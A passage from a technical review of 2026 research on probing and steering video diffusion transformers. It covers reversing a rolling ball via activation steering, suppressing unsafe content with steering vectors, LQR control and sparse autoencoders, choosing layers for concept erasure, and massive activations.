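To test whether the models use these directions, Kneifl and colleagues tried to reverse the direction of a rolling ball. They chose 52 seeds for which the unsteered model made the ball roll left, and steered each video to the right. The steering vector came from a probe trained on all grid positions separately, so it had a different part for each position. During the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, they rotated every activation at one block about a quarter of the way towards the part of the vector for its position. A program then tracked the ball and classified its motion.

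They compared this with two alternatives. One rotated the activations in the opposite direction, which should never make the ball roll right. The other left the activations alone and replaced "left or right edge" with "right edge" in the usual prompt's description of where the ball leaves.

| Share of left-rolling seeds | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled right after steering | 45% | 35% | 31% |
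| Rolled right after changing the prompt | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Rolled right after opposite steering | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Still rolled left after opposite steering | 77% | 50% | 33% |

(With exactly 52 seeds, neither 45% nor 1.7% is possible, so some of these figures must come from a slightly different number of videos.)

Steering worked better than the prompt in all three models, unlike in most such comparisons in language and image models. But it failed on more than half of the seeds, and the last row suggests that it often damaged the video. With opposite steering, the balls should have kept rolling left, but the program could no longer assign many of them a clear direction, including two thirds of those in Open-Sora.

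Steering in the opposite direction is also a fairly weak control, since it pushes the ball the way it is already moving. A random vector of the same strength would show how often disturbance alone reverses a ball.

A successful reversal also doesn't prove that the model has a variable for direction. The vector has a separate part for every place and time, so it could work by placing the ball on the right in later frames. That would control the motion, but it would be more like drawing a path than changing a direction.

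### Why a single vector failed

Kneifl and colleagues also tried adding the same vector at every position, as researchers often do in language models. Adding it weakly didn't reverse the ball's motion, and adding it strongly ruined the video before the ball reversed.

This is probably because the ball covers so few positions. Suppose there are 100 positions, and reversing the ball requires adding 10 at three of them and nothing elsewhere. Averaging this change over all positions gives a uniform vector that adds 0.3 everywhere. The sum of squares falls from 3 × 10² = 300 to 100 × 0.3² = 9, or 3%, which is about the share Kneifl and colleagues measured in a real example. Making the vector 33 times stronger would restore the 10 at the ball, but it would also add 10 to the 97 background positions. In the videos, strengthening the vector smeared the picture or moved the whole scene sideways before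 the ball changed course.

Unusually large activations may also contribute. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found them mainly in the first frame and at the borders of later frames.

Using a separate vector for each position, however, makes the probe very large. Wan's grid has 32,760 positions with 5,120 numbers each, so the probe has about 168 million weights. Kneifl and colleagues could fit a usable probe this way for left against right, but not for the other quantities. The accurate probes for speed and gravity all used averaged activations, which don't specify where to make the change. Steering only the positions around the ball might solve this, but during generation nobody knows in advance where the ball will be.

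### Motion in video encoders

Some related experiments use video encoders, which turn an existing video into activations but don't generate video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied the encoders V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Speed was readable from the first layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through. In the generators, by contrast, the probes worked from the first few blocks to the last.

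Changing the direction of motion that a probe read from an encoder required many vectors at once. Using one probe vector left the reading more than 80 degrees from the target, while using all the dozens of probe vectors together brought it within half a degree. Joseph and colleagues contrast this with language models, where one vector can often control a complex behaviour such as refusing a request. They caution that diffusion models may represent motion differently than the encoder does.

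*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that a single vector can control whether the encoder VideoMAE treats a video as physically possible. The vector came from a probe at layer 5 that was right about 70% of the time. Adding the vector to every position made the probe classify all 72 test videos as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify them all as possible.

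This is weak evidence of control, because the same probe supplied the vector and measured the effect. Adding a multiple of w to h raises w·h for any video, whatever w represents. Alam also found that the vector had no effect when added after layer 5 and concluded that the network represents physics at or before that layer. But a change in a later layer can't affect a probe that reads layer 5.

### Telling possible from impossible videos

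In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generator's activations can be used to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. They ran the generation process backwards on real and simulated test videos, from the clean latent to noise, and recorded activations along the way. They then used linear probes to classify each video as possible or impossible.

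The probes averaged 81% accuracy across two benchmarks with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. On a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2, both generators and encoders scored only about 55 to 68%.

How video generators compare with encoders depends on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) tested the generator LTX-Video on IntPhys 2 with a stricter score, which counts a scene as correct only if both possible clips rank above both impossible ones. Random guessing would score 17%. With linear probes, LTX-Video scored 50% and the best encoder 51%, but with probes that use attention to combine information over time, LTX-Video scored 48% and the best encoder 74%.

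Esmati and colleagues also compared the blocks where probes best detect plausibility with the blocks where added noise most reduces it. Probes worked best on block 22 of 30 in Wan, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX-Video. The researchers then added random noise to one block at a time during generation and used the probes to score the resulting videos. In Wan and CogVideoX, noise in early blocks lowered plausibility most. LTX-Video was sensitive to noise in both early and late blocks.

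So the block where a probe works best isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. However, damage to an early block passes through more of the network than damage to a late one, which could produce part of this pattern in any model. The noise may also have harmed the videos in general rather than their physics specifically.

### Does the network add information?

Kneifl and colleagues and Esmati and colleagues both conclude that the network constructs physical information that its input lacks, because linear probes do better on the activations than on the latent. Probes for plausibility performed at chance on the clean latent.

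Ghorbani (2026) points out in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* that this can't be literally true. In these experiments, the network computes its activations from the latent, the prompt or first frame, and sometimes random noise. This computation can't add information about the video, but it can make existing information easier for a linear probe to read.

Ghorbani used linear probes on Wan's clean latents to pick the impossible video from a pair. Accuracy was close to chance, at 50 to 54%. It rose to 78% when the probes were given the absolute size of each latent value's change from frame to frame instead of the value itself. A vanishing object may raise some values and lower others, and these changes can cancel in a linear probe unless their absolute values are taken first.

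He also tested models that generate the movements of a human skeleton, where he could calculate the physics exactly. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on one model's activations predicted balance in the final motion with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a linear probe on the model's own estimate of the clean motion. Carefully tuned nonlinear probes scored 0.89 on the estimate and 0.86 on the activations, and combining the two inputs gave no improvement. The exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where adding activations to the estimate raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 at the same stage, but this advantage had almost disappeared by 60% of the way through.

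The gravity results for video models may therefore reflect how conveniently the network arranges information rather than how much information it adds. The arrangement still matters for steering, because adding a vector is also a linear operation.

### Why the videos still break physics

Estimating a ball's speed from a given video is also easier than generating a ball that moves correctly. In the probing experiments on video models, the input already contained a complete motion, even if noise obscured it. A generator that starts from pure noise has to produce the ball's position in every frame.

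*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in the small version of Wan 2.1, mainly with a prompt for a basketball that falls and bounces. At first, the attention maps for the word "basketball" showed several possible positions for the ball in each frame. By about step 5 of 50, only one remained. This is consistent with Kneifl and colleagues' decision to steer only in the first quarter of denoising.

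The choice can go wrong because of how the model encodes position. It uses *rotary position embedding* (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their row, column and frame, so attention between frames favours positions with similar rows and columns. If the ball's position in one frame settles early, attention pulls the ball in other frames towards that position. In one failed video, the leading candidate for the ball's position in frame 14 at step 2 was low and plausible. At step 3, the ball's position in frame 10 settled, and a higher position became the leading candidate in frame 14. The finished video showed the ball hanging in mid-air.

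Li and colleagues also found that the model makes little use of some information that can be read from its attention heads. When they switched off a small group of heads whose maps traced the ball's path and which strongly affected the output along it, the path collapsed. Switching off other heads that traced the path just as visibly only shifted the starting position slightly.

To weaken the pull towards the same place, they multiplied the row and column angles by a factor below 1 in the early steps. With a factor of 0.75, for example, two places 20 rows apart get the same rotation as places 15 rows apart normally would. On 343 test prompts, this raised the physical common sense score from 29.5% to 39.9%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Rewriting the prompts raised it to 44.3% without any change to the model, and combining all three methods raised it to 62.7%. The improvement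 supports the RoPE explanation, but the remaining failures suggest that RoPE isn't the only cause.

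## Steering and erasing concepts in video models

Adding the same vector at every position couldn't reverse the direction of a rolling ball, probably because the ball covers so few positions. This method is more likely to change properties that usually affect much more of a clip, such as nudity, the season or the overall amount of movement. Most work on steering video generators concerns such properties, and much of it aims to remove unwanted content like gore or a real person's face.

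### One direction for unsafe content

In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a uniform vector on nine open video models. For each model, they generated videos from risky prompts and had a classifier label each one safe or unsafe. They then averaged each video's activations over all positions and the early denoising steps, and used supervised principal component analysis to find the direction most closely related to the labels. With only two labels, this method reduces to a mean-difference vector, safe minus unsafe.

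During the first half of generation, they add a multiple of this vector to one block's output at every position. They then rescale each activation component to keep its overall size across the clip the same, which prevents oversaturated colours.

The share of videos that the classifier labeled safe rose for all nine models, on average from 51% to 74% with SafeSora prompts and from 25% to 46% with SafeWatch-Bench prompts. Both collections include harmful requests. With adversarial prompts, the small version of Wan 2.1 produced safe videos 42% of the time without protection, 61% with a prompt filter and 79% with the vector.

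Steering caused some loss of visual quality. An automatic preference model rated the steered video above the unsteered one on visual quality in 39% of comparisons for SafeSora and 47% for SafeWatch-Bench, where 50% would mean no difference. For the three models that animate a given image, the SafeSora figure was only 12% to 20%.

### Correcting only the remaining error

A fixed steering vector changes the activations by the same amount whether or not they are already moving in the right direction. LA-LQR, from Hong and colleagues, measures how far the activations are from the target and adjusts the change accordingly. It uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a method from control engineering for keeping a system near a target with as little intervention as possible.

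The method treats generation as one long chain of states. Their version of Wan 2.1-14B has 40 blocks and takes four denoising steps, so there are 160 points s at which to intervene. The preparation has four stages:

1. **Collect differences.** The model processes 20 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a single red vase" and "a single vase". For nudity, the target is the version with clothed people.
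2. **Find a small subspace.** Hong and colleagues summarise the activation differences with 64 directions for each group of blocks. Each direction covers the whole clip, so it can have different values at different places and times. Multiplying the activation x by a matrix P made from these directions gives a list of only 64 numbers, z = P·x.
3. **Set a target.** The average difference between the paired prompts, expressed in these 64 numbers, is e. Rescaled to length 1, it gives the concept direction v. The current strength of the concept is v·z, and the target strength is β = λ·‖e‖, where the user chooses λ.
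4. **Approximate the network.** Near a typical generation, a small deviation δz and a correction u affect the next point approximately linearly:

δz at s + 1 ≈ A·δz + B·u

A describes how the deviation would continue on its own, and B describes the effect of the correction. A has only 64 × 64 entries, instead of the quadrillions needed for the full activation. The regulator then finds a matrix K for each point that minimises a weighted sum of future deviations and future corrections. During generation, the correction is

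u = (β − v·z)·K·v

If the target strength is 10 and the current strength is 7, the correction is 3·K·v. The correction is zero at a strength of 10 and reverses direction above 10. A fixed vector would add the same amount in all three cases.

Hong and colleagues calculate A and B on one prompt and reuse them for others. They justify this by showing that A differs much less between 20 prompts than random matrices differ from each other, which is a fairly easy test to pass. They acknowledge that the approximation may get worse for adversarial prompts.

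In the main experiments, the controller reads the video activations but adds its correction to the text vectors used in cross-attention. It adds the same 5,120 numbers to every text token, which keeps B small and was enough to control the concept. Steering the video positions directly also worked, but it overshot more easily and produced more artefacts.

The table compares LA-LQR with three other methods. SAFREE removes unsafe directions from the text encoding, the weight edit imitates adding a fixed vector, and the text vector is Ekin and Gandelsman's method. GPT-4o judged whether each video was unsafe. The similarity score measures how closely GPT-4o's descriptions of the steered and unsteered videos match.

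| Method | Wan 2.1-14B: unsafe | Wan: similarity | HunyuanVideo-1.5: unsafe | Hunyuan: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | not applicable | 31.5% | not applicable |
| SAFREE | 26.1% | 0.671 | 28.6% | 0.711 |
| Weight edit | 36.3% | 0.828 | 32.6% | 0.739 |
| Text vector | 31.9% | 0.785 | 32.6% | 0.725 |
| LA-LQR | 14.6% | 0.613 | 12.2% | 0.645 |

LA-LQR removed the most unsafe content but also changed the videos most. Some of that change is unavoidable, since removing gore from a video should change its description. The weight edit scored high on similarity, but it hardly removed anything at the strength Hong and colleagues used. They found that stronger settings caused severe artefacts.

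LA-LQR wasn't better in every category. On HunyuanVideo, 24% of the terrorism videos remained unsafe with LA-LQR, the same as with SAFREE, compared with 16% with the weight edit. For animal abuse, the share of videos with large movements fell from 96% to 59%, so some videos may have been less harmful because they were more static.

The results also don't show how much the feedback contributes. LA-LQR acts at every block and step, and Hong and colleagues chose its settings for Wan separately for each category. A fixed correction applied at the same points, with the same amount of tuning, would be a better comparison. REINS can't serve as that comparison because the two studies used different models and judges, and REINS' gains on SafeSora ranged from 14 to 36 percentage points depending on the model.

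### An SAE for a video generator

SAeUron showed that SAE features can be used to remove styles from images. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to the video models CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. Its encoder uses convolutions, so a feature's strength at one position also depends on neighbouring positions. The convolutions process each frame separately, and a penalty on abrupt changes between frames keeps the features steady over time. Adding this penalty raised similarity to the original videos from 47 to 66 on a scale up to 100.

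The SAE has two branches. The context branch learns the background, and the concept branch learns the targets, with a separate group of features for each target. To train them, Wang and colleagues make a mask from the video model's attention map for a target's name. The context branch must reconstruct everything outside the mask and stay close to zero inside it, while the concept branch supplies what is missing inside. Training also penalizes each group of features for activating outside its target's mask or on other targets.

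After training, they score every feature for a target c:

score = μ_c · max(0, log(μ_c / μ_base))

Here μ_c is the feature's average strength on the target, and μ_base is its highest average on the background or any other target. Suppose one feature averages 2 on Donald Trump and 1.5 on Barack Obama, while another averages 1 on Trump and 0.1 on everyone else. The first scores 0.58 and the second 2.3, so the second is the better Trump feature even though it responds less strongly to him. The method also discards features that respond to too few examples of the target or fall outside the group reserved for that target.

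During generation, the program recalculates a mask M at each step in a chosen part of the process. It marks positions where the target's features are active and the context branch is weak, so it can follow a moving person through the clip. The program then combines two predictions, one for the user's prompt and one for a safe alternative:

u = u_prompt − s·(u_prompt − u_safe)·M

With s = 1, the model follows the safe prompt inside the mask and the original prompt elsewhere. The features therefore determine only where the safe prompt applies.

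On new prompts, EraseSAE reduced the nudity rate from 28.3% to 2.6% on CogVideoX and from 68.1% to 7.1% on HunyuanVideo. The strongest competing method, which retrains the model, reached 2.9% and 10.9%. EraseSAE's main advantage on CogVideoX was that it changed less of the video, with a similarity score of 75 compared with 42 for the retraining method. For five celebrities, a face detector's average recognition rate fell from 63% to 8% on CogVideoX and from 67% to 19% on HunyuanVideo. Generation took almost twice as long on HunyuanVideo, which normally needs only one prediction per step.

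### Whether the features stand for single concepts

Wang and colleagues describe their features as monosemantic, meaning that each stands for one concept. For each feature, they measured the share of its activity across the five celebrities that came from its assigned person. The average was 0.76, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary SAE. A feature that responded equally to all five would score 0.20.

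The training directly penalised features for responding to the wrong celebrity, so the high score mostly shows that this penalty worked. The score also covers only five people, so a feature that responds to Trump but not to the other four could still respond to many other men with similar hair.

Their comparison of ways to use the features on HunyuanVideo is more informative:

| Intervention | Nudity rate | Similarity to original (0–100) |
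|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | not applicable |
| Subtract the target's features | 51.3% | 62.3 |
| Set all activations inside the mask to zero | 6.6% | 53.5 |
| Follow the safe prompt inside the mask | 7.1% | 65.7 |
| The same, with an ordinary SAE | 12.8% | 57.0 |

Subtracting the features left most of the nudity in place. The features are much better at locating the target than at controlling it, as is true of many SAE features in language models. Even an ordinary SAE worked fairly well when it was used only to provide the mask. The training masks came from attention maps, so it would be useful to know how well those maps would work as masks without an SAE.

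EraseSAE therefore doesn't show that a dictionary trained without labels would find interpretable features in a video generator. Wang and colleagues write that no one had studied SAEs in text-to-video diffusion models before. Related work uses video encoders instead. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) trains a dictionary of 16,384 features on V-JEPA 2, with at most 32 active at each position. It uses an ordinary reconstruction objective, without masks for chosen concepts. It isn't clear whether anyone has trained a dictionary this way on a video generator.

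### Which layer to change

Kundu and colleagues found that safe and unsafe videos became easier to tell apart in later blocks, but that steering worked best about halfway through the network. Steering early blocks had little effect. Steering late blocks ruined the videos, which the classifier counted as safe, so the safety score was perfect. The middle is a compromise because later blocks represent the content better but leave fewer blocks after them to respond to the change.

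The best layer may also depend on the concept. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied this in the 24-layer text encoder of Wan2.2-5B. Their method, CLEAR, trains an SAE while learning a weight for each layer. It gives more weight to layers where features specific to the concept are strong relative to features that harmless prompts also activate. By the end of training, one layer has nearly all the weight.

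CLEAR chose layer 2 for a breed of dog, layer 6 for parachutes and layer 18 for nudity. Across ten kinds of objects, it reduced the share of frames containing the target from 61.8% to 12.8%. The retraining method used in the EraseSAE comparison left the target in 24.5% of frames. Testing every layer separately would have taken 24 times as much computation.

The evidence that each concept has its own best layer is weak. In a manual search of every fourth layer, intervening at layer 12 removed the dog completely, while the layer CLEAR chose left it in 4.8% of frames. For nudity, all the tested layers from 2 to 16 reduced the rate from 67% to 11% or less, but the videos' prompt-match score fell from 0.23 to between 0.05 and 0.11. Layers 18 to 22 kept the videos closer to the prompt but left more nudity. This looks more like a general trade-off between removing nudity and matching the prompt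 than a sign that nudity has its own best layer. The paper also reports nudity rates of both 10.9% and 32.9% for layer 18, so something other than the layer must have a large effect.

Xie and colleagues also compared CLEAR with a mean-difference vector. CLEAR left nudity in 11.1% of frames, compared with 24.5% for the vector, but its videos matched their prompts less well (0.175 against 0.199). At a lower strength, CLEAR did worse than the vector on both measures, leaving nudity in 28.4% of frames with a prompt match of 0.194. CLEAR's SAE may therefore have removed more nudity in the first comparison only because it steered harder.

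### Movement

Verbs are harder to locate in a video than nouns, because a movement happens over several frames. Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, produce a map for a word in each frame, then select the internal features that respond to motion. The resulting maps show when and where the movement takes place, and the method needs no training. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) separates attention heads that mainly connect positions within a frame from those that connect different frames. Displacements calculated from the heads that connect different frames follow the real motion more closely.

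While these maps only locate movement, *TokenDial* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2026) changes it with learned vectors that act as sliders for both the amount of motion and appearance. The method adds one vector per block to the video positions and keeps the model's weights frozen. For appearance, training adjusts the vectors until a separate video-recognition model detects the desired change, such as a person getting older.

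For motion, they track how image features move between frames, which gives a motion field m, and minimise

L = ‖m − γ·m_fixed‖²

The target is based on m_fixed, the edited video's own motion, which training treats as a constant. If a point moves 2 pixels per frame and γ is 1.5, the target is 3 pixels per frame. Once the point moves that far, the target becomes 4.5. The vector therefore learns to increase movement without copying the timing of another clip. A second term keeps the first frame similar.

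In a study, 212 participants clearly preferred TokenDial's motion sliders to the alternatives, which either changed the motion very little or made it incoherent. This is consistent with the failure to reverse a ball with a uniform vector, because many positions can share the same change when the goal is to make everything move more. TokenDial also trains its vectors for their effect on the finished video, while the ball experiment took its direction from a probe.

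In an ablation, Liu and colleagues trained a text token with the same objective, and it produced almost no change. The edit's range was 0.011, compared with 0.412 for vectors at the video positions. Hong and colleagues steered successfully through text, which suggests that text steering isn't always this weak, but they changed every text token at every block and mostly wanted to remove content.

Steering at video positions can also limit an edit to one place or time. TokenDial applies the vector everywhere for two steps, then uses the attention map for a word as a mask. In one example, a mask over time brightens an aurora only towards the end of the clip. The vectors can still carry unwanted associations from the recognition model. One vector for "older" also made people heavier until Liu and colleagues removed that component.

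Relations between objects may need a different kind of intervention. Stoppani, Shenaj and Bacciu (2026), in *Scene-Graph Steering for Video Diffusion Models*, train a small network to predict from attention maps whether, for example, a cyclist is to the left of a mailbox. During the first 8 of 50 steps, they adjust the noisy video itself to make the requested relations more likely. This raised CogVideoX-5B's accuracy on prompts with several relations from 22.5% to 39.2%. The adjustment depends on the current video, so the method does not produce a reusable vector for "left of".

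### Very large activations

Steering can also improve a video without adding or removing a concept. Cheng and colleagues found that a few values in the activations of four video models were often more than 50 times larger than average. In Wan 2.1-1.3B, the main one is in dimension 1,188 at every position. These *massive activations* are largest in the first latent frame, smaller along the borders of later frames and smallest in the interior.

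The pattern seems to come from the network that compresses the video, which leaves the least content in the positions where activations are largest. The network encodes the first frame alone but combines several later frames into each latent frame. When Cheng and colleagues replaced one latent frame at a time with its average, replacing the first did only about a quarter as much damage as replacing a later one. The network also fills the area beyond the picture's edge with zeros, so border positions receive less content. Even a video of a single constant colour produced a visible ring around the border of the latent.

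Large values in an activation reduce how much a block changes a position. Before each attention part and MLP, the network normalises the activation, which roughly means dividing it by its length. The activation (3, 4, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the last number is 12 instead, the result is (0.23, 0.31, 0.92), so the first two numbers reach the block at less than half their previous strength.

Cheng and colleagues tested the rescaling effect by changing the large number at the first-frame and border positions in 100 videos. Setting it to zero made the next block's updates at those positions 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. Raising it to 2.5 times the largest value in the clip roughly halved the updates. Updates in the interior changed much less, and mainly through attention. The updates responded in both directions, which is good evidence for the effect.

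Strengthening the effect during early denoising improved the videos slightly. The overall score on VBench, a set of automatic quality tests, rose from 81.39 to 81.76 for Wan 2.1 and from 80.26 to 80.37 for LTX-2. Changing a randomly chosen number instead gave no improvement. Nine people preferred the steered videos in 55% to 58% of comparisons on three models. The method adds almost no computing time. However, it can weaken subtle movements, so part of the apparent gain in stability may come from reduced motion.
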